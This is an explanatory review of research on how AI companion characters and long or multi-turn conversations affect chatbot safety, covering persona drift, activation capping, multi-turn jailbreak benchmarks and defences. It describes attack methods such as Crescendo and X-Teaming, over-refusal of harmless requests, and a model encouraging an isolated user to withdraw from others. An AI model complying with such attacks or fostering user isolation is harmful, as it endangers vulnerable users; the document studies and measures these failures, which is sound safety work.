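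Luz de Araujo and colleagues saved each dialogue and cut it at ten points, from an empty history to the full 102 exchanges, because holding a new conversation of that length for every safety question would have been too expensive. At each point they added one test question as the next message. The safety questions came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a Python script. Because they used the same histories and questions at every length, no hard conversations were left out of the results.

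At the start, models with a character refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than the plain models did. As the dialogues went on, they refused more harmful requests, eventually matching or exceeding the plain models' refusal rates. Their refusals of harmless requests rose in the interviews but fell in the task dialogues. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, helped with staging a massacre for a television show when the question came first, but refused after 102 interview exchanges.

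The paper plots the refusal rates as curves without listing the percentages, so it shows the direction of these changes more clearly than their size. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did estimate the effect of scale, sorting the models into three size classes with Gemini at the top. Each step up narrowed the gap in harmful-request refusals between the character and the plain model by about 5 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 8). Some differences remained significant even for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though much stronger models have since replaced it.

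A refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of safety for a character. The judge, a language model, counted a response as a refusal only if it explicitly declined to answer. A small Gemma model playing Michael Scott answered a question about shooting a politician as if it were about exposing the politician's failings. The rambling answer was harmless but counted as a failure to refuse. Gemini, playing the sarcastic teenager Juno MacGuff, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address because Juno was nobody's personal assistant, and this counted as excessive caution. The judge applied the rules accurately, agreeing with a human on 98% of 50 responses. But some of the initial gap between characters and plain models could come from the manner of their answers rather than their harmfulness, and showing how much would require a judge that assessed actual harm.

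The results are evidence against estimating a product's failure rate by adding the separate effects of character and conversation length. Suppose a plain model complies with 4% of harmful requests in a fresh session and 5% after 100 exchanges, and the same model in character complies with 12% in a fresh session. Adding the 8-point effect of character and the 1-point effect of length to the 4% baseline gives 13% for a long conversation in character, and multiplying the effects gives 15%. If the character's effect wears off as it did in the experiment, the true rate would be near 5%. Separate tests of the two features would miss this protective interaction.

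The experiment's long dialogues are longer than 99.99% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs, but they are not long for a companion app. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from a companion app's records, contains 27,218 messages from ten people over 430 active days, or about 63 messages a day. At that rate, a user and a companion would complete 102 exchanges in just over three days. The benchmark's conversations also don't closely resemble an interview or a series of recipe requests. The messages were mostly greetings, accounts of the day and running jokes, and the companion spoke first on 217 of the 430 days.

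### How characters fade

The change in refusals was part of a wider loss of character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had the judge rate each reply for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. In the task dialogues, the ratings were significantly below their starting level by the seventh exchange and never recovered. In the interviews, they fell only in the last part of the dialogue. Answers to personality questions also moved from the character's known traits towards those of the plain model. In a separate analysis, the researchers looked for patterns of wording that distinguished a character's answers from plain ones, and found 41% fewer after the full dialogue than at the start.

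The models still had the character description, because it stayed in the system prompt throughout and every dialogue fit within their context windows. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation history dilutes the description's influence. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already found significant drift within eight rounds in models such as Llama 2 70B. However, their test had two chatbots talk to each other, so each may have caused the other to drift.

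Long histories can change a model's default character too. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 recent models from ten organisations after long coding sessions, looking mainly at how they described themselves and what tone they used. Drift scores ranged from −0.15 to 1.00, and 17 of the models scored at least 0.30. Neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict its score. Replacing the history with a summary, as many companion apps do, did not reliably undo the drift. These scores measure manner and identity, and a model can change its tone without becoming less safe.

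Where the app puts the character description may also matter. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) grew out of a failure in which an agent's character was no longer in the system prompt but was still evident from the conversation. The agent later appeared to return to its role, and the paper's experiments test whether such an apparent return is real. An app that trims its input carelessly could create the same situation, so two apps with the same model and character description could behave differently.

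Companion companies have a strong incentive to prevent the character from fading, since users come for it. They might repeat the description every few messages or train the character into the model. If playing the character causes the lower refusal rate at the start, a product that maintains the character could also maintain that lower rate. The improvement over time in *Persistent Personas?* would then be smallest in the products that stay in role best. No result here tests this directly, but the possibility is a good reason not to count on long conversations to restore safety.

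Fading can't explain everything in the experiment, either. The characters faded less in the interviews than in the task dialogues, yet the models refused more harmful requests late in the interviews than late in the task dialogues. If the models were only returning to their default behavior, their refusal rates would also stop at the plain model's rate, but with some characters they went past it. Perhaps a harmful question stands out more after a hundred friendly questions about someone's life than after a hundred unrelated tasks.

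### Why a character changes what a model refuses

One explanation is that the character gives the model conflicting instructions. Models often refuse by saying that they are AI assistants and can't help, but the prompt in *Persistent Personas?* told the model never to reveal that it was an AI, so refusing in this way would break that instruction. Consistent with this explanation, models with a character were also worse at following ordinary instructions. The gap was smaller in larger models, which may be better at handling several demands at once.

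Zhao and colleagues showed that a system prompt can override safety training when the two blatantly conflict. A prompt that combined a character with unsafe instructions cut Llama 3's refusal rate on one benchmark from 91.4% to 63.3%. But an AI companion's prompt would normally contain no unsafe instructions, so this doesn't show that an ordinary character has the same effect. A better test would remove only the rule against admitting to being an AI from a character's prompt. If the refusal rate recovered, a company could fix much of the problem by changing that rule.

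Fictional framing may also explain the results: the model treats its words as lines in a story, where a villain is expected to say cruel things. When Gemma 3 27B played Lestat in a fresh session, it responded with theatrical relish to a question about hurting someone. The low refusal rates of the copies trained as Freddy Krueger and Gaston also fit this explanation. But if fiction were enough by itself, kinder fictional characters should show a similar drop. The copy trained as Queen Catherine, a character in a drama, refused more often than the copy trained as Stephen Hawking, a real person. The character's morals therefore seem to matter more than whether the character is fictional, although comparing single copies gives only weak evidence.

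More direct evidence supports a third explanation, that playing a character moves the model away from the default assistant whose behaviour developers trained to be safe. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this movement inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Lu and colleagues had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average for the default assistant. The difference is a direction called the Assistant Axis. The dot product of a response's activations with this direction measures how assistant-like the model is in that response.

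To see whether this position was related to safety, they combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions and followed each of the 2,750 opening exchanges with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The further the opening response was from the assistant end, the more often the model then gave a harmful answer. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Responses near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. When responses were far from that end, the frequency of harmful answers depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

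A correlation of this kind could arise if harmful roles simply happened to be unlike an assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore changed the activations themselves, using a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the list of activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2 × v, which moves the position up to 5. The formula changes the activations only along the axis.

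They tested capping on persona prompts written as attacks. Without capping, these prompts raised the rate of harmful responses from 0.5–4.5% to 65.3–88.5%, depending on the model. These rates don't estimate harm in ordinary use, because the designers of such prompts pick personas that are likely to comply with harmful requests, and the prompts generally have much larger effects than ordinary characters. Capping cut harmful responses from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on tests of ability. This is good evidence that a model's position along the axis helps cause harmful responses and isn't merely a sign of them. The harmful responses that remained must have another cause, or one that capping doesn't reach.

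The three models were not among the most capable even when the study appeared, and none had been trained to reason step by step. The remedy also requires access to a model's activations. A company that runs an open-weight model could use it, but one that uses a closed model through an online service would need the developer to apply it.

The same study found that a model can leave its default character without any instruction to play another. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, and gave the tested models no system prompt. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but moved away from it when the user confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one example, Qwen presented itself to an increasingly isolated user as a companion who would always be there, and encouraged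 the user's plan to withdraw from other people. With capping, it suggested contact with others. These examples don't show how often such failures occur, but a test consisting of blunt requests for help with crimes would miss failures of this type.

This seems to contradict *Persistent Personas?*, where long dialogues brought models back towards their default, but the content of the messages may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the axis. Practical questions and requests for explanations kept the model near the assistant end, and could bring it back after it had left. Many XSTest prompts are short practical questions, so asking one may itself move a model whose character is fading back towards the assistant just as it is being tested. A companion's user is more likely to mention something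 worrying in the middle of an emotional conversation, as in the remark to Mara about skipping dinner. Inserting such remarks at the same ten points would show whether the recovery in refusals extends to them.

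## Experiments with attackers who adapt over several turns

*Persistent Personas?* asked harmful questions one at a time and didn't press the model after a refusal. Other researchers simulate a hostile user who reads each reply and changes the next message to get around a refusal. They usually use a language model as the attacker because the tests need thousands of messages. Most people who use a companion app presumably don't behave like this, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But some of these studies test the same models in both single-turn and multi-turn conversations, which makes them useful evidence on whether a safety ranking carries over from one to the other.

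### Fifteen models tested both ways

In May 2026, Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security software, compared 15 closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, and the attacker could adapt during each attack. The attack success rate (ASR) counts each prompt as one attempt in the single-turn test and each whole attack as one attempt in the multi-turn test. The table shows nine of the models, ordered by single-turn ASR.

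| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
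| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

The failure rate rose for 12 of the 15 models and fell for Amazon's three Nova models. It changed by more than 15 percentage points for eight models. An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found multi-turn failure rates two to ten times the single-turn rates.

The rankings agree only moderately. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, is between 0.45 and 0.51. The exact value depends on the order of GPT-5.4 and three Claude models, which all have single-turn rates between 2% and 4%. The estimate uses Cisco's rates, a single-turn rate of 3.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), and rates of about 9.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, which follow from the combined scores quoted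 in Shvartsman's *Cisco Built an LLM Security Leaderboard*. If someone picked two of the 15 models at random, both tests would rate the same one safer about two times in three.

Nova 2 Lite accounts for much of the disagreement between the two tests. It has the lowest multi-turn rate but ranks twelfth on the single-turn test. Without it, the correlation is between 0.63 and 0.71. A company that chose the model with the best single-turn score would have picked Claude Opus 4.5, which also has the second-lowest multi-turn rate. Choosing GPT-5.4, a runner-up, would have been riskier, because it is only 0.55 points behind Opus 4.5 on the single-turn test, which is within the margin of error, but 13.5 points behind on the multi-turn test.

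Some of the multi-turn differences could also be due to chance. Each model faced about 466 attacks, so a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about 3 points if the attacks are independent. The margin is wider if attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, and there were nearly five attacks per conversation. Seven models have multi-turn rates between 11.16% and 16.20%, and a buyer should treat most of them as tied.

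### What the two rates leave open

Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests differ in more than the number of turns. They draw their attacks from different collections. The single-turn techniques listed on Cisco's leaderboard include many ciphers and other encodings, while the multi-turn attacks use five conversational strategies. A model that is bad at spotting encoded requests could fail the single-turn test and do well on the multi-turn one, whether or not conversation affects its safety. This may have happened with the Nova models.

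Extra chances could explain much of the rise in the other models. By the repeated-chances formula, about ten independent tries at GPT-5.4's single-turn rate of 2.74% would produce its multi-turn rate of 24.68%. Claude Opus 4.5 would need between five and six tries to reach its multi-turn rate. Cisco's figures therefore don't show that each try becomes more likely to succeed against these models as a conversation goes on. But more chances can't lower a failure rate, so the Nova results need another explanation.

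Cisco's researchers also chose many of the prompts because they were known to work well against models. They warn against reading the results as estimates of how often harm occurs in real use. They did not recheck the existing success labels, so any difference in the judge's accuracy between the two tests would affect the comparison.

The tests ran without a product's system prompt, filters or other software. Cisco's leaderboard uses the same approach, but Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who introduced the leaderboard, note that some cloud providers apply filters that testers can't switch off, so some scores may reflect those filters.

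The multi-turn test covers some harms that matter to a companion app, including encouragement of suicide, emotional abuse and sexual role-play. But most categories had only about five attacks per model, too few to compare models on a single category. Across all 15 models, attack success rates by category ranged from 3.70% for bomb threats to 61.33% for murder. In every category, an attacker sets out to produce the harm, so the test does not measure harms that a companion might cause unprompted.

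Cisco has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies need protection outside the model, because it sells such protection in a product called AI Defense. It also has a business connection with Anthropic, one of the developers it ranks. Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that the product would use an Anthropic model to attack other systems. Both facts are good reasons to look for independent results, though neither shows that the measurements are wrong.

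### The same opening questions under pressure

A smaller study, *MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026), avoids the problem of different attack material. Every conversation started with one of 466 questions that a patient might ask a medical chatbot. After the first response, an attacker sent three more messages. In one version these were written in advance, and in another GPT-4o-mini chose them live after reading the conversation. A judge scored each response separately.

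| Model and attacker | Turn 1 unsafe | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, follow-ups written in advance | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, live attacker | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, live attacker | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The two models were statistically tied on the opening questions, so a buyer relying on a single-turn test would have had no reason to prefer either one. By the fourth turn, against the same live attacker, GPT-4.1-mini was failing 19 times as often as the other model.

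The table gives the share of unsafe responses at each turn, not the share of conversations with at least one, so extra attempts alone can't explain the increase. If the risk had stayed constant, GPT-4.1-mini would have scored about 35% at every turn. Something about the later turns made it fail more often, but the design doesn't show whether the cause was the accumulated history or more persuasive messages. Sending the same follow-ups in fresh sessions would help separate the two.

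When an attacking model rewrote the prepared follow-ups to suit each reply but kept the same sequence of tactics, the fourth-turn rate was 59.7%, almost the same as with fixed wording. Letting the attacker choose its own tactics raised the rate to 78.8%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 became safer as the attack continued, apparently because it detected the manipulation. It explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first responses and 38.8% of its fourth. However, its low final rate depends on which model was attacking. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the attacker, the second-turn rate was 49.4% instead of 28.3%. Sheoran and Hao couldn't extend this comparison to later turns because the attacking Claude increasingly refused to write the messages. It refused on 53.9% of fourth turns, and the software passed its refusals to the target model as if a user had written them.

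The judge in this study was also GPT-4o-mini, and it saw only the latest message and response. Neither target model had a system prompt, so Sheoran and Hao call their results a lower bound on the safety of real products. That bound may not hold for companion apps, where the system prompt may contain a character that makes the model refuse less.

### More tries or a better conversation

Multi-turn attackers can often start again after a conversation fails, sometimes many times, so a high success rate may reflect repeated attempts more than the conversation itself. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these restarts in *MT-JailBench*. They ran five published attack methods against four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3), using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. An attack succeeded if the judge accepted at least one response as fulfilling the request.

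Zhang and colleagues first ran each method much as its inventors had intended, with up to 50 exchanges per request. In the limited version, they allowed each method at most ten exchanges, with up to three retries per turn and no restarts. They also rescored the results under a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if three different judges all agreed. The table gives each method's average success rate across the four models.

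| Attack method | Original conditions | At most ten exchanges | Three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 88.7% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 32.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 85.9% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 19.2% |
| X-Teaming | 77.8% | 54.5% | 62.3% | 45.8% |
| Crescendo | 57.9% | 58.8% | 50.4% | 48.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 53.0% | 23.8% | 34.0% | 16.7% |
| Average | 72.6% | 57.4% | 41.0% | 32.6% |

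Allowing fewer tries removed about a fifth of the successes on average under either scoring rule, though ActorBreaker lost more than half and Crescendo lost none. The choice of judge mattered more than the number of tries. Requiring three judges to agree cut the average success rate from 72.6% to 41.0%. Some of the discarded successes may have been real, since a single overly cautious judge can reject an attack, but a multi-turn rate from one lenient judge could still be roughly twice as high as one from a stricter panel.

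The limited attackers still had up to ten chances, so the remaining successes can't all be credited to the conversation. A direct test would give a single-prompt attacker ten fresh attempts at each request and compare the results. Some indirect evidence suggests that conversation matters. With both restrictions in place, the two most successful methods were Crescendo and X-Teaming, the only two that write each new message based on the replies so far. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's way of writing messages with those of other methods, its success rate fell substantially. Replacing its way of revising failed messages, or of deciding when to retry, made less difference.

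In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues let two attackers make up to 15 full runs at each request. One chose a different strategy for each run, while the other kept the same strategy and relied on randomness to vary its messages. They eventually reached similar success rates, which suggests that repetition can achieve much of what varying the strategy does. A tester who doesn't report the number of runs therefore omits a factor that can change the score as much as the design of the attack.

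The ranking of attack methods changed more across these conditions than the ranking of models. GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate of the four models against every method in every column of the table, but its rate against Chain of Attack ranged from 11.3% to 81.1%. These results are therefore more useful to a company for choosing the safer model than for estimating how many incidents to expect.

Rankings were less consistent across attacks among stronger models. In a larger comparison of 21 models, Crescendo succeeded on 25.2% of requests against GPT-5 and 30.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. X-Teaming succeeded on 32.7% against GPT-5 and 3.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore each truthfully cite a multi-turn test in which its own model was the safer of the two.

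The larger comparison also independently checks Cisco's results, since four models appear in both studies. Zhang and colleagues built a stronger attack, CrescendoX, by combining parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming. It succeeded on 18.2% of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.5% in Cisco's study), 24.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.0%), 63.5% against Gemini 3 Pro (73.4%) and 81.1% against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on (43.5%). In both studies, attacks succeeded far less often against the two Claude models than against the other two, but the order within each pair was reversed.

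### How quickly an attacker succeeds

An attack success rate doesn't show how hard the attacker had to work. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, addressed this with a test called STING, in which the attacker tries up to ten strategies for each harmful task, each in a conversation of up to ten turns. They record which strategy is the first to succeed. From this they calculate the share of tasks on which an attacker has succeeded by the first strategy, the second, and so on. Adding up these shares gives a measure called Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD):

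RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10),

where D(s) is the share of tasks broken within the first s strategies. Suppose that two models both end up failing on 60% of tasks. If every failure in the first model comes on the first strategy, its RMJD is 10 × 0.6, or 6. If the second fails on another 6% of tasks with each strategy, its RMJD is 0.06 + 0.12 + … + 0.60, or 3.3. The ordinary success rate treats these models as equally safe. An attacker who gives up easily would find the second one much safer.

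Talokar and colleagues tested agents, which are models that can use tools to do things such as send messages or post online. They used 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, with four versions of each. The AgentHarm score includes partial credit for each step the agent completes, so it is not an attack success rate. A score of 100 would mean the agents completed every harmful task in full.

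| Model | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 strategies | STING, up to 10 strategies | X-Teaming, up to 5 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were the two safest models both on single prompts and under STING. Gemini 3 Flash moved from last place to third because its score barely rose while the scores of Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 roughly doubled. The models ranked similarly by RMJD and by STING score.

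The increases partly reflect the number of tries. The STING column takes the best result from up to ten conversations, while the single-prompt column comes from one message. Most of the gain for Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 came from the first five strategies, but almost half of the gain for GPT-5.1 came from the second five.

X-Teaming, which was designed for chatbots, scored lower on every model than a single plain prompt did. In the slides for *Helpful to a Fault*, Tarun, Mandal and colleagues concluded that chat-style attacks don't carry over well to agents. This is a reasonable reading, but a low score doesn't mean that the conversation was harmless, because an attack that gets a model to write something harmful earns little credit on AgentHarm unless the model also uses its tools. STING also used Gemini 3 Pro to plan its strategies, while X-Teaming relied entirely on Qwen3-Next, so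 a better planner may account for some of the gap between them. A companion app that lets its character send emails or buy things needs a separate test of those abilities, even if it does well against chat attacks.

### Settings and added protection

The setting that made the largest difference in Cisco's study was the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Turning it on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. The single-turn rate fell much less, from 34.15% to 23.98%. The 12 models other than Grok and Gemini 3 Pro had multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 30.85%, so changing this one setting on Grok made about twice as much difference as swapping the worst of those models for the best.

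A companion company might well turn reasoning off, since it slows replies and adds to the cost. If the company had chosen its model using scores measured with reasoning on, those scores would not apply. The Grok result is only one case, though, and more reasoning isn't always safer. Talokar and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did less harm with medium reasoning than with either none or high reasoning. Even when reasoning was on, CrescendoX still succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast on about four requests in five.

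A company can also add a safety instruction to the system prompt. Talokar and colleagues found that this lowered Qwen3-Next's harmful-task score under STING in English by 38.9%, from 67.8 to about 41, and its score on harmless tasks by only 5.7%. A filter that checked the user's messages for attacks reduced the harmful-task score by only 3.8%. OpenAI's moderation service, which checked both sides of the conversation, reduced it by 12.5%. These results fit the concern that a filter may miss harm that builds up over several innocuous messages.

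Sheoran and Hao tried a defence that combined features of a filter and an instruction. A classifier model labelled each user message as harmless or as a type of medical risk. If it detected a risk, the software added a warning for the chatbot to read. Against the live attacker, this cut GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe rate at the fourth turn from 78.8% to 26.6%. By then the classifier chose the right category less than half the time, but it still usually labelled risky messages as some type of risk.

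However, it also flagged 45% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Those prompts sound harmful, so the rate for ordinary questions would probably be lower. A companion that often received needless warnings might still become tiresome to talk to.

Other defences did little against a strong attack. Zhang and colleagues tested three against CrescendoX, including one designed specifically for multi-turn conversations. The attack succeeded on 88.7% of requests to the larger Llama 3 model without a defence, and on 79.1% to 84.1% with one, depending on which was used. On GPT-4o, the rate was 84.3% without a defence and 80.4% to 86.2% with one. A company can't assume that adding any filter will bring a multi-turn rate down to the published single-turn rate.

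### Cisco's proposals for reporting

Cisco wants developers to publish single-turn and multi-turn rates side by side and to document how settings such as reasoning mode affect safety. It also makes three more specific proposals:

- Developers would report success rates for each of five multi-turn strategies whenever they release a model.
- A company would hold back a new version for review if its failure rate rose by more than 3 points on any of the three most successful single-turn techniques or the three weakest content areas.
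- Any model whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points would get a manual review before deployment.

The first proposal would let buyers see whether a model was particularly weak against role-play, which might matter for a product built around a character. In Cisco's results, the average attack success rate ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but for every strategy the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 percentage points.

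The 3-point threshold in the second proposal seems too tight. Cisco chose it to exceed the largest margin of error on a model's overall single-turn rate, 2.11 points, but the rate for a single technique is measured on far fewer prompts. With 100 prompts and a failure rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 9 points. Noise would therefore trigger many reviews unless the test sets were much larger.

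The third proposal would flag eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the best multi-turn result, but it would pass a hypothetical model that failed 60% of the time on both tests. It is useful for judging how misleading a single-turn score is, but a company choosing a model should look at the multi-turn rate itself.

A combined score can hide a model's weakness against multi-turn attacks. Cisco's leaderboard averages the percentages of single-turn and multi-turn attacks that a model resists, and gives its top grade, "Excellent", to averages of 85% or more. GPT-5.4 earns that grade with an average of 86.3%, although it resists 97.26% of single-turn attacks and only 75.32% of multi-turn attacks.

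### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. Cisco's leaderboard has added several newer models to both of its tests, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, so a buyer can compare the two rates for those models.

High scores on other security indexes don't establish how well newer models handle long attacks. The August 2026 edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 98.01 on the company's main security index and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of 97.40. Cisco had measured a multi-turn failure rate of 13.53% for Haiku, so a model can score in the high nineties on one test and still have a substantial failure rate on another. The adversarial part of the Artificial Analysis index tests whether refusals hold under common attack techniques, and its results may also differ from performance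 over a long conversation.

The safety research organisation FAR.AI measures a model's resistance by what it would cost an attacker to break its safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports July results for four models, tested under the same conditions on requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could break Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Newer models from different developers still differed widely in resistance, at least for these harms.

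## Experiments with simulated users of companions and chatbots

Researchers study how models treat users who want company by having another model play a lonely, anxious or infatuated user and letting the two talk. They look for harms that jailbreak tests leave out, such as a companion manipulating the user or a chatbot missing a hint about suicide. The value of the results depends on how closely the simulated users behave like real ones.

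### Ten models as companions

In October 2026, *CompanionSafe* introduced CompanionEval, a benchmark that tests companions at four conversation lengths. It has 1,300 settings, 100 for each of 13 kinds of harm. Each setting combines a user profile, a companion character suited to that user, and a two-sentence scenario that gives the user a reason to write. Each setting also includes one failure to test for, such as dismissing the user's feelings as trivial.

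Gemini 3.8 Flash plays the user, with instructions that describe the target failure. It must steer the conversation towards that failure while staying in role, and keep up the pressure if the companion deflects. The model playing the companion sees only its character description and the conversation so far. Claude Sonnet 5 then reads the whole dialogue and labels it unsafe if any of the companion's responses shows the target failure, so the attack success rate (ASR) counts each dialogue as one attempt. Each length has its own set of dialogues.

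| Model | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns | 7 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 3.50% | 5.09% | 5.39% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 10.30% | 14.78% | 18.45% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72% | 6.93% | 8.44% | 9.86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 6.98% | 8.21% | 8.12% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73% | 8.42% | 10.13% | 9.62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.00% | 20.14% | 27.44% | 32.21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02% | 25.55% | 32.76% | 38.98% |
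| GPT-4o mini | 16.93% | 35.08% | 44.05% | 49.84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 40.49% | 51.30% | 57.91% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18% | 39.70% | 48.59% | 51.06% |
| Average | 9.80% | 19.71% | 25.08% | 28.14% |

The average attack success rate (ASR) rises by 18.34 percentage points between one and seven turns, a relative increase of 187%. The judge probably adds little error to these averages, since on a sample of 390 dialogues it gave an ASR of 18.65% and human annotators gave 17.27%.

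The choice of simulated user matters much more. The researchers tried four models in that role, using 130 of the settings and three of the companion models. The ASR was 5.13% with GPT-4o mini as the user and 18.65% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They chose Gemini for the main experiment because it produced the most failures, so an app's ordinary users would presumably see fewer failures than the table shows.

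### Accumulation or erosion

The total could rise simply because each turn is another chance to fail, but the paper gives enough detail to check whether safety also weakens as the conversation goes on. Among the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, 16.42% first failed at turn 1 and 43.56% after turn 3, including 15.92% at turns 6 or 7. These figures imply that 40.02% first failed at turns 2 or 3 and 27.64% at turns 4 or 5.

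At the average rate, 2,814 of 10,000 seven-turn dialogues would become unsafe. Of these, 462 would fail at the first turn, which is 4.6% of all 10,000. Another 1,126 would fail over the next two turns, which is 11.8% of the 9,538 dialogues still safe after turn 1, equivalent to a constant rate of 6.1% per turn. The third column of the table continues this calculation, and the fourth uses a different method.

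| Turns | Share of unsafe dialogues that first fail here | Per-turn failure rate within seven-turn dialogues | Per-turn failure rate from comparing lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.42% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| 2–3 | 40.02% | 6.1% | 5.7% |
| 4–5 | 27.64% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| 6–7 | 15.92% | 3.0% | 2.1% |

Failures accumulate over the seven-turn dialogues, but the failure rate per turn does not rise steadily. It goes up slightly after the first turn and then falls. A constant rate of 4.6% per turn would give a total of 28.2%, almost exactly the measured 28.14%.

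The first-turn rate is puzzling, however, because one-turn dialogues failed about twice as often, at 9.80%. If each of seven turns had an independent 9.80% chance of failure, about 51% of dialogues would fail at least once. One possible explanation is that the simulated user opens more gently when it has time to build up pressure, but the instructions printed in the paper don't include the number of turns. Some failures may also be dated too late, because the researchers treat the earliest turn the judge quotes as the first failure, and the judge might quote a blatant failure at turn 4 while leaving out a milder one at turn 1.

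Comparing dialogues of different lengths avoids this dating problem. Failures occurred in 9.80% of one-turn dialogues and 19.71% of three-turn dialogues. If 9.80% of the three-turn dialogues also failed on the first turn, then 11.0% of the rest failed over the next two turns, or 5.7% per turn. By this method, the failure rate falls after turn 1. The two methods give different results for the early turns, but both show the rate falling after turn 3.

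These figures don't show that companions become safer as they talk. They pool ten models with seven-turn failure rates from 5% to 58%, so early failures among the weak models and in difficult settings could hide safeguards weakening within individual conversations. The simulated user also controls the pace and adapts to each deflection, so turns 2 and 6 are different tests. And seven exchanges are very few for a companion app, less than a quarter of a day's messages at the pace recorded in *RealCompanion*.

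### When one bad reply leads to another

A count of first failures also omits how a companion behaves after its first failure. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) scored every response from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting a false belief confirmed or becoming dependent on the chatbot. In 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, the average score rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis.

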